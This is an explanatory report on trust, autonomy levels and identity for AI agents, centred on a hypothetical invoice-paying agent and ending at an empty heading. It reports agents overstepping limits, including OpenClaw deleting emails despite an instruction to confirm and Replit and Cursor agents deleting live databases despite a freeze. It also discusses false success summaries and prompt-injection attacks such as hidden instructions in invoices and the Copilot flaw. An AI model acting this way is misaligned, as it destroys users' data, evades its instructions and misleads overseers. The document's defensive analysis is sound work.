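# Trust and assurance for AI agents in practical use

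## What AI agents are and what it means to trust one

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. For example, an agent with a browser and a card number can buy a plane ticket, while a chatbot would only describe the available flights. Companies began deploying these agents in earnest in late 2023, after OpenAI gave programmers a standard way to connect its models to other software, and deployment rose steeply in 2025. Agents now write code, send messages, move money and change records, often without anyone checking each step. Anyone who uses an agent is relying on it, and research on trust and assurance studies what would make that reliance reasonable.

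Definitions of an AI agent differ. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure, defines an agent as any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, uses a scale, on which a system is more "agentic" the harder its goals, the more complicated its surroundings, the better it copes with the unexpected and the less supervision it needs. If a clerk must approve every payment, the software is no longer an agent under the first definition, although the same model still reads the same e-mails with the same access. A definition based on the loop of tool calls does not specify an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it acts without human input, which the deployer can adjust.

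### The parts of an agent

The model itself only turns text into more text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, called scaffolding, which gives the model an instruction and a list of available tools. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs a command, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another request. Each use of a tool is called a tool call.

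The accumulated text serves as the agent's memory, sometimes together with saved notes that carry over to later sessions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long job the scaffolding has to condense the earlier part, and the agent loses whatever the condensed version omits. An agent also holds credentials, which are digital proofs, such as a token or key, that a mail server or a bank checks before allowing access. These credentials largely determine how much harm a mistake can do.

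One model may power thousands of agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for the model as it runs for one user, with its own history, tools and memory, much as an operating system can run several copies of one program. A good reputation earned at one firm is therefore weak evidence about how another instance of the same model will perform with different tools and a messier inbox.

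### One invoice, from instruction to payment

Take an agent that reads a company's supplier e-mails, matches the invoices to orders and pays them. On a Friday a clerk tells this invoice agent to pay the supplier invoices that came in this week. For one of them the work might run like this:

1. The agent searches the mailbox and opens a message from a paper supplier, with an invoice for $4,180.
2. It looks up the order in the purchasing system: 40 cartons at $104.50, which comes to $4,180.
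3. It checks the warehouse record and finds that the cartons arrived.
4. It takes the supplier's account number and submits the payment to the bank.
5. It marks the invoice as paid and writes the clerk a summary.

An agent can go wrong because its instructions leave something out. The clerk surely did not mean to include the invoice that the company is disputing, but did not say so. Shavit and colleagues give a cruder example. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. Traditional software would have needed exact rules from the start. Chan and colleagues note that agents can adapt to under-specified instructions. That same flexibility means an agent can pursue the wrong goal.

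Even with the right goal, the agent may take a wrong action. It could pay $41,800, or pay twice because the supplier attached the invoice again to a reminder. Human clerks make these errors too, but more slowly. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that with no person in the loop, an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices.

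The e-mail itself is also a risk, because an outsider wrote it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads so that it serves someone other than its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white page, to treat a new account number as verified. A human wouldn't see it, but the agent receives it in the same stream of text as the clerk's instruction, and language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A specially written e-mail could make it give away sensitive information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw the month before and knew of no customers who had been affected.

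A fraudster can deceive an AI agent without giving it any instructions. *Your attacker has an AI assistant too* (Hardy, 2026), a consultant's newspaper column, sketches a wire transfer in which the supplier, the invoice and the amount are all genuine, but the account number has been changed because of an e-mail. The e-mail comes from the managing director's own address, uses his phrasing and refers to a real earlier exchange, and nobody phones to check. It contains false information but no hidden command to filter out, so an agent that resisted every prompt injection could still believe it.

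How much harm any of this does depends on what the agent can access. Suppose that whoever set up the invoice agent, to save trouble, gave it credentials that also let it add new suppliers. Firms traditionally have different employees register a supplier, approve the invoice and release the money, so that a thief needs accomplices. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, puts this risk ahead of invented figures: an AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments may collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

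The agent finishes by writing a summary, which is model output like any other and can be false. It may report "All 14 invoices paid" when the bank has rejected one of the payments. If the clerk reads only the summary, the error stays hidden until the supplier complains. Developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes is an advantage over human staff. But the record helps only if somebody compares it with the summary.

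### Who stands around the agent

Shavit and colleagues describe how several parties could have prevented the purchase of the plane ticket to Japan, which means each can blame the others. The developer could have built a more reliable model. The deployer could have required explicit approval for purchases. The user could have chosen not to let software known to be unreliable make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent.

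The developer builds the agent, the deployer puts it to work, the user instructs it, and a counterparty is an outsider it deals with. For the invoice agent, the AI company that trained the model and the software firm that wrote the scaffolding are both developers. The company that buys the agent and connects it to the company's bank is both the deployer and the principal. The clerk is the user, and the suppliers and the bank are counterparties.

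The user and the principal are easily confused, and in private life they are usually the same person, who may also be the deployer. At work they differ. If a clerk tells a company's agent to pay a cousin's firm for nothing, the clerk is the user but the company is the principal, and an agent that simply obeys its user will help the clerk steal from the company. Counterparties have a different problem because they see only the messages and payments that reach them. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical protocols can show a counterparty that an agent exists and was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

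### Trust, and deserving it

Trusting an AI agent means relying on it without checking each thing it does. Trust in this sense is an attitude of the person who relies on the agent. It leaves that person exposed to failure, and past some point it shrinks as the checking grows, so a clerk who re-examines every payment does not trust the invoice agent much. Philosophers tend to define trust more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Annette Baier's test, that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but a broken one does not betray them. People deciding whether to use an agent do not need to settle whether software could ever betray anyone.

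Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, which is trustworthy if it deserves to be trusted to behave in a particular way. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that all trust in AI is trust that some contract will hold, and that the contract must be explicit before anyone can usefully discuss the trust. A contract here is an expectation about behaviour, not necessarily a legal document. For the invoice agent, it might be that the agent pays each genuine invoice once, for the amount of the order, to the account already on file, and passes everything else to a person.

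Their account also implies that the agent with fewer errors is not always the one to trust. They compare two models that are each right half the time. One errs at random, while the other errs in a pattern that an explanation can reveal, so its user can anticipate when it is likely to be right and trust it in those cases. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent that misreads only handwritten invoices may be more useful to a company than one that makes half as many errors at random, because a person can process the handwritten ones.

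People often trust agents that are not trustworthy. Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported, she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her e-mail and had told it to confirm before acting, but it deleted hundreds of messages in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying it was "like I was defusing a bomb". She blamed overconfidence, because the same workflow had gone well for weeks on a toy inbox.

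The failure came during "compaction" of the large inbox, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. Compaction condenses an agent's memory and could well remove an instruction to ask first, though the news reports rest on Yue's own posts. Yue had some reason to trust the agent after weeks of success, but that success was with a small inbox, and Jacovi and colleagues treat every contract as conditional on its context. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, her trust had a little justification, because it rested on some good evidence, but it was not well-grounded, because the agent was not really trustworthy.

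An agent can also be reliable before anyone has enough evidence to know it. Suppose the invoice agent would keep its contract in every situation the company will meet, and that it pays 300 invoices without a mistake in its first three months. If each invoice carried an independent 1% chance of error, a clean run of 300 would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. So the finance director can't comfortably rule out an error rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 200 wrong payments a year at 20,000 invoices a year. The 300 invoices may also have included no attempted fraud, in which case an agent that would obey the first hidden instruction it met could have the same record.

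The agent deserves trust, but nobody can show that it does. The director lacks assurance, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that people can rely on the agent for a stated use. Without assurance, even a sound agent may go unused for important work. Chan and colleagues expect that companies may want additional assurances before giving agents economically valuable work, because robustness against attack is so hard to achieve. *Governing AI Agents* argues that without visibility, consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with anything consequential.

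### The idea of agent infrastructure

Safeguards can also sit outside the model, and much of the work since 2023 has focused on these. Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices, including requiring approval for some actions, monitoring agents automatically, making their actions traceable to someone and keeping them interruptible. In 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to improve visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. In 2025, Chan, Wei and colleagues named the wider idea agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with the world. They compare it to road safety, which relies on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. They give this infrastructure three functions: attributing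 actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties, shaping agents' interactions, and detecting and remedying harmful actions, for instance by reversing them. They do not rank the different kinds of infrastructure, but note that a way to undo an agent's mistakes is useful even to the first company that installs it, whereas an agent's ID is useful only once other parties recognise it. More recent work on attribution includes *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which sets out a protocol for tracing an agent to its owner without registering every agent beforehand.

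Long-term AGI concerns are worries about very capable future AI, above all that people will permanently lose control of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies with the stated goal of building it. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that humans will be unable to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, whereas the clerk with the invoice agent could check every payment but has decided that it is not worth the time.

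## Autonomy: how much freedom agents are given

An agent's autonomy is the freedom people give it, whether deliberately or through neglect. If a clerk stops checking the payments an invoice agent makes, the agent gains autonomy even though its software hasn't changed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice. With the same model and tools, one developer could build an agent that asks the user before every step, and another could build one that never asks.

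Capability is what an agent can do successfully, and access is what its tools and credentials can reach. Neither determines how much autonomy it has. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent running unsupervised in the background with only a calculator as a tool, which gives it a lot of autonomy but almost no access. For the invoice agent, capability concerns whether it matches invoices to orders correctly, access concerns whether its credentials let it add suppliers, and autonomy concerns whether a person checks payments before they go out.

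*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a control scheme that treats autonomy and permission separately. An agent with permission to take part in a payment might be limited to proposing it, or might be allowed to pay after a human approves or to pay on its own within set limits. At the highest level of autonomy, it may also delegate some of its authority to other agents.

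Capability limits how much autonomy is sensible. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents several scales side by side, including one from Morris and colleagues, who expect higher levels of autonomy as AI progresses towards AGI. But a more capable model only makes more autonomy possible, and someone still has to decide whether to grant it.

### Five levels, by the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. To sort agents by risk, it adopts a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, in which each level is named for what is left for the user to do.

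| Level | The clerk's role | How the invoice agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as finding the order that matches an invoice. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan. The agent matches routine invoices while the clerk deals with disputed ones, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads the work. It asks the clerk for knowledge it lacks, such as how the company treats part deliveries. |
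| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares each payment and asks for a yes or no. Otherwise it contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, for example without a password. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the invoices by itself. The clerk can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. |

At level 3 the agent consults the clerk with an open question, while at level 4 it asks the clerk to approve a finished choice. The approver's job is therefore quicker, and easier to do badly. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and note that if a simple approval is the only safeguard against a risky result, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval. A company that believes it is running a level 4 agent may in effect be running a level 5 one.

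Agents already work at close to level 5. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), research agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a draft paper. The logs of all five runs contain no research advice and no requests for permission. A human supplied the access key and opened the terminal, and automatic messages restarted the agents when they hit usage limits. In three runs, the agent mistook an old restart message for a new one after software condensed its memory, and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. The mistake did no harm there, but an agent in a payment system could pay an invoice twice through the same kind of confusion.

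An agent's level of autonomy is harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on test tasks with no help, then adding more user involvement each round until it passes. This finds the least supervision the agent needs to succeed, which looks a lot like a measure of capability and is hard to reconcile with their view that the designer chooses the level. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores the scaffolding code instead of running the agent. This method can show whether an approval step exists, but not whether the person approving reads what it displays.

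### What people allow in practice

The most detailed evidence on how people use this freedom is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, though nearly all of them are software work. Thousands of customers use the API to run their own agents on Anthropic's models. It covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic sees only separate tool calls there and can't reliably join them into sessions.

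In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users and a return from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks both contributed. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner with no less freedom.

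By default, Claude Code users had to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

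The figures don't establish this, though it is plausible. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive from the start. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. And people supervise less closely for reasons other than trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, how closely software practitioners watched their agents depended partly on time and fatigue.

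Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had its own model, Claude, classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% (about 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 270,000 calls appeared to have no human involved. The true number is probably higher, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none and rarely made the opposite mistake. Human involvement was less common on high-complexity tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

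The 0.8% irreversible share is an average over calls, so long jobs count for more. Nearly half the sampled calls were for software engineering. A coding agent that edits files 200 times and then sends one irreversible e-mail has an irreversible share of 0.5%, even though every job ends with an action it can't undo. The invoice agent makes perhaps six calls per invoice, and one of them moves money, so its share would be about twenty times the average.

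All these figures come from one provider, and other companies' agents may behave differently. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic sees each API call in isolation, so it can't tell whether a person reviews the result later or whether a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to harm. It also can't reliably tell real work from tests. One of the riskiest groups of calls involved planting backdoors to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes that many of these cases were security evaluations. These errors can make the percentages too high or too low, so they are better read as orders of magnitude.

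Later data mostly show people granting agents more freedom, though unevenly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, and the employee at the 99th percentile had it running for about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. Outside OpenAI, the median user ran agents only occasionally, and about two thirds of users never ran two at once. OpenAI's staff are not typical, because they have unlimited use and know the models well, but their use may be an early sign of what others will do.

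Run length can also overstate an agent's autonomy. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports a 99.9th-percentile run length of 94 minutes among companies using Claude Code in spring 2026, about twice Anthropic's figure. But that measure includes idle time, and one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

Even in long sessions, people keep more control over what an agent does than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. At least in this data, which a model again classified, experts therefore get the most work out of each instruction and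 are also best placed to notice when it goes wrong.

Default settings may now affect how much autonomy agents have more than individual users' trust does. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August, partly because of an experiment on how people handle approval prompts, the company made automated approval the default for new sessions on its paid individual and team plans. In this mode, a second program allows or blocks each action. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Someone who has never thought about the setting now has a more autonomous agent than a new user had in February, so a rise in approvals without a human would no longer be strong evidence of what users have learned.

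### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

1. Models can complete long tasks alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate.
2. In real use they work alone for much shorter stretches, about 42 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile.
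3. Lack of ability does not explain the gap. The longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and among Anthropic's own staff the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
4. So agents could handle more freedom than people give them.

Newer models have strengthened the first premise, but a 50% success rate is too low to show that an agent can handle a task. No company would keep using an invoice agent that got only half its payments right. Failures in METR's tests also had no real-world consequences.

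The second premise compares different quantities, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's five hours is how long the task would take a human, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If an agent did five hours of human work in 20 minutes, there would be no gap despite the short run. Codex data allow a fairer comparison because they estimate how long each request would take a human. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that over 70% of users asked for a task worth more than an hour of human work in May 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users asking for more than eight hours' worth had risen nearly tenfold since January. Not all of these requests succeeded, but if there was a large overhang in early 2026, people have been using some of it up.

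The evidence for the third premise is mixed. jellyfishresearch saw a jump with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, whose longest turns spiked above 150 minutes before settling near 90. But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck. By August, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for human input caused 80% of session delays.

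This suggests that people limit agents' autonomy more than the models' abilities do. But waiting for a person may be useful. In the February data, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval. Often the agent needs information it has no way to get on its own. For example, even a smarter invoice agent couldn't tell that the company is disputing an invoice if nobody has written that down.

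Coding agents can probably finish longer jobs than many users give them, but this doesn't show that it is safe to leave them alone. That depends on how much harm a failure would do and who would catch it. Software is a favourable case because people can test code before they release it, whereas Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Anthropic recommends making sure that people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than simply giving agents more control.

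### Does a good record earn more freedom?

Most people who give an agent more freedom do so because it has worked well so far. Companies treat new employees the same way, and the approach is reasonable. But it assumes that the new work resembles the old, that the agent has not changed, and that any serious weakness would already have appeared.

The first assumption did not hold for Summer Yue, whose real inbox was much bigger than the test one, as SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) notes. A bigger inbox can be a different job for an agent, even though a person would see it as more of the same work. She could not have seen this from the agent's earlier record.

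Giving an agent more freedom changes the work itself. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 1,000 payments, the clerk refuses six, and all 994 that go through are correct. The company's books show no errors, but the agent and the clerk produced that record together. Without the clerk, the agent would have made six wrong payments. A finance director who wants to know how the agent would do alone should look at the refusals and ask whether the clerk was still reading the prompts by the end.

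Model updates also make it hard to build a long track record. The February study refers to METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5, and by August, after versions 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic was recommending Opus 5 for long-running work. A company that wanted a full year's record of one model before loosening its controls would never have got it. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse when the developer changed the model, the tools or the environment, but renewal would be quicker after minor updates. That seems right, because the company can still use what it has learned about its own suppliers and approval rules. It can also run last quarter's invoices through the new model, with payments switched off, to see where the two versions disagree, although this won't reveal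 problems that only new kinds of invoices would cause.

Rare, severe failures are the hardest to detect from an agent's track record. For example, an agent might have a 1 in 100,000 chance, on each invoice, of sending the company's entire $2 million balance to a fraudster. At 20,000 invoices a year, the company has about an 82% chance of a year without such a loss, which most finance directors would take as good news. Yet the expected loss is $400,000 a year. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300,000 invoices without a failure, which would take 15 years. This also assumes that the risk stays constant, which it may not, because fraudsters look for companies that have stopped checking.

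*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists cases in which agents destroyed live data. A Replit agent deleted a company founder's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes, and a Cursor coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Nine seconds is a fifth of the median Claude Code turn, so a user who relies on interrupting the agent might not have finished reading what it was doing. Nobody knows how many sessions pass without incident for each such case, so these cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They do show that an agent's usual performance is a poor guide to how badly it can fail.

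Pooling records would help, because a provider sees millions of actions and could notice a failure that any one company would meet once in a decade. But the provider would still need to know that the action was a failure, and Anthropic can't tell from API traffic whether a trade really took place. In the announcement that made automated approval the default, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

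A good record can justify giving an agent more freedom if something else limits the damage. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 correct payments to existing suppliers with no help from the clerk. The company can be fairly confident that its error rate on such payments is below about 0.3%. If the bank refuses any payment from the agent above $500, the expected loss is at most $1.50 per payment, which is probably less than the cost of the clerk's time. The bank should also enforce a daily limit, since an agent stuck in a loop could make many $500 payments in a few hours.

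## Identity: which agent acts, and for whom

A bank can hold the invoice agent to a $500 limit only if it can tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. If the agent signs in with the clerk's password, the bank will apply the clerk's limit, which may be $50,000. An agent's identity is the set of facts that distinguish it from other agents and people and connect it to whoever it works for. There are several kinds of these facts, and people often mistake proof of one kind for proof of another.

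### Four questions in one word

A bank employee who asks who sent a payment may want to know which software sent it, which running copy of that software, on whose behalf, or with what authority. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, divides existing credentials in a similar way, but it splits the software into the model and the agent's configuration, and groups the principal (whoever the agent acts for) and the authority as "delegated" identity.

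The name of the model gives little information about the software, since one model can power many different agents. The name is also hard to check. Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, but as Otsuka and colleagues point out, nothing in a model card proves that a company is running the model described there.

If a malicious invoice hijacks one copy of the invoice agent, the company will need to identify that copy to stop it and leave the others working. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, can distinguish thousands of copies by giving each a short-lived certificate after checking properties of the process. The certificate identifies the process but doesn't show what the agent will do. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, add that SPIFFE doesn't establish which model is running inside the process.

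An agent has no legal standing of its own, so its authority has to come from a person or an organisation, called its principal. Knowing who the principal is doesn't tell you how much authority the agent has. A company might have one agent that only reads invoices and another that pays them.

Identity is also different from permission. A bank can know exactly which agent is asking for a payment and still refuse it. Neither identity nor permission guarantees good conduct. If the invoice agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice and pays a fraudster $400, the bank could still have correct answers to all four questions, and the payment would be within the limit. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

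Someone can also change the agent behind a valid credential. Ramil and colleagues describe an attacker who registers an identifier, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a record of its normal behaviour. That could catch a crude swap, but legitimate updates change behaviour too, and a model that misbehaves on one invoice in a thousand would look much like the old one.

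### Delegated access, step by step

Delegation is a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent. The usual technical means is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use someone's account at another service without having the password. OpenID Connect builds on it and adds proof of who the user is, which is how people sign in to one website with an account from another. For the invoice agent, delegated access could work like this:

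1. The clerk signs in to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues credentials, with a password and a code from a phone. The agent receives neither.
2. The clerk agrees to what the agent is asking for, and the server issues an access token. This is a short message with the server's digital signature. It contains identifiers for the clerk and the agent, the service the token is for, the actions it allows and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away.
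3. The agent attaches the token to each request it makes to the purchasing system. The purchasing system checks the signature, the expiry time and the allowed actions, and refuses anything the token doesn't cover.
4. The agent starts a sub-agent to read an attachment. It presents its own token to the server and receives a narrower one for the sub-agent, which allows reading that one message for five minutes.

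The last step is called token exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for it in 2020. The token can carry the agent's identifier, in a field called "act" (for actor), alongside the user's. Otsuka and colleagues say that each handover in such a chain must narrow the set of permitted actions. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs.

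If the attachment contains a hidden instruction, the narrow token limits the damage because the sub-agent can't pay anyone. But the sub-agent can still pass a false account number back to the invoice agent, which has permission to pay, and no token check would detect this.

An agent that borrows the clerk's password has none of these limits. It can do everything the clerk can, possibly including changing the phone number the bank calls to confirm a payment. Its access doesn't expire after an hour, and the company can't cut it off without locking out the clerk too. The practice is still common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, long strings that programs use in place of a password, and the rest let them inherit a person's credentials.

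### What the log can prove

Suppose the finance director discovers that the company paid its paper supplier $41,800 for a $4,180 order. The bank's log shows the payment, but how much more the director can learn from it depends on how the agent signed in.

| The director's question | The agent used the clerk's password | The agent had its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clerk or the agent submit the payment? | The log shows only the clerk's name. | The log shows the agent, acting for the clerk. |
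| Which copy of the agent was it? | There is no way to know. | The log shows the copy, if the server gives each one a separate identifier. |
| Had anyone authorised a payment of this size? | The clerk's full access applied. | The director can compare the payment with the limits in the token. |
| Did the clerk want this payment? | The log can't show this. | The log can't show this either. |

If a clerk and an agent share a password, the clerk cannot show that a mistake was the agent's, and a clerk who steals can blame the agent. Separate credentials largely fix this, but an ordinary token works for anyone who holds a copy, so the log shows only that someone used the agent's token, and that person could have stolen it. The server can reduce this risk by tying the token to a secret key that only the agent's process holds.

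The last row needs other evidence. The clerk's instruction mentioned no amounts. To find out why the agent paid ten times too much, the director needs a record of what the agent read and how it used that information. A bank doesn't have such a record.

### Proposals and standards

OAuth's designers had ordinary applications in mind, and several groups have proposed extensions for agents. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from the ID token in OpenID Connect, which carries information about the human user. They add a similar token that describes the agent, and a delegation token that links the two and sets out what the user allows. They also suggest a central server that automatically applies a user's policy to all of that user's agents, so that a finance director, for example, could lower a spending limit without anyone having to reconfigure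 each agent.

This approach is attractive because companies already run OAuth and OpenID Connect, so they could add agents without replacing their sign-in systems. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) takes the same approach, defining standard fields for an agent's identity, its chain of delegation, and attestation, which is signed evidence about the software that is running. Both proposals come from researchers, and a bank has no obligation to recognise either.

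Official work on agent identity was at an early stage when Otsuka and colleagues surveyed it in April 2026. The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper that identified five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation. A separate AI Agent Standards Initiative had begun in February. At the IETF, a draft that combines existing standards into a design for agents was still an individual submission, and its security sections were unwritten. The OpenID Foundation had proposed "on-behalf-of" sign-in, so that an agent would no longer appear to a service as the user. The European Union's digital identity wallet is for citizens and doesn't cover agents.

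Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no single standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The most mature part is proving which program is connecting, and SPIFFE is ready for production use there. OAuth handles one handover of authority well, but it has no standard way to verify a longer chain of handovers, and its permissions are too coarse to express much of what a principal wants. For example, a token can allow "make payments", but OAuth has no standard permission for "pay invoices that the company isn't disputing".

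Products for identifying agents have developed faster than the standards. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues described an "increasingly capable stack" of these tools, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, but warned that they were changing too quickly for any survey to stay current for long. A company can therefore give its invoice agent a proper identity inside its own systems, but getting other companies to recognise that identity is much harder.

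### Long jobs and long chains

The four steps above assume that the clerk is present while the agent works, but agents often keep running after the clerk has left. The research agents described in the previous section worked for up to 11.7 hours, which would require 11 renewals with one-hour tokens. OAuth allows an agent to renew its token without the user, through a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. But this means the agent may still be paying invoices on Saturday for a clerk whom the company dismissed on Friday evening.

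The company can cancel the agent's access, but this may not take effect immediately. Many services check a token's signature themselves instead of contacting the authorisation server each time, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. An agent that makes one payment a minute could make up to 60 more payments with an hour-long token. Shorter-lived tokens reduce this number but need to be renewed more often. The server could also send a request to the clerk's phone whenever the agent needs new authority, but Otsuka and colleagues argue that this can't keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make.

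Whether the agent should stop depends on whose authority it was using. The company, as the principal, still wants its suppliers paid. For work like this, it makes more sense for the company to give the agent its own standing authority and record the clerk as the person who started the job. A personal agent that books someone's holidays is different, because its authority comes from that person and should end when they withdraw it.

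Chains of agents across several companies are harder still. Suppose the invoice agent asks the paper supplier's agent for proof of delivery, and the supplier's agent asks a freight firm's agent. The freight firm has never dealt with the company that received the paper, so it has no reason to trust tokens from that company's server. The supplier's agent would probably use its own credential, and the freight firm's log would show a request from the supplier but not which company began the chain.

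The token exchange standard lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but it requires services to decide on access using only the current agent and the token's main contents. The list therefore helps investigators afterwards but doesn't control access. The rule that authority must narrow is also hard to enforce across companies. A server can compare the old and new tokens if they use the same list of permissions. But the freight firm's server has its own list, and it isn't obvious whether "read delivery records" there is narrower than "match invoices to orders" somewhere else. Otsuka and colleagues call the lack of a deployed standard for verifying these chains the central gap in accountability. Even a perfect record of the chain wouldn't settle who has to pay for a mistake.

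### Agents on unwilling websites

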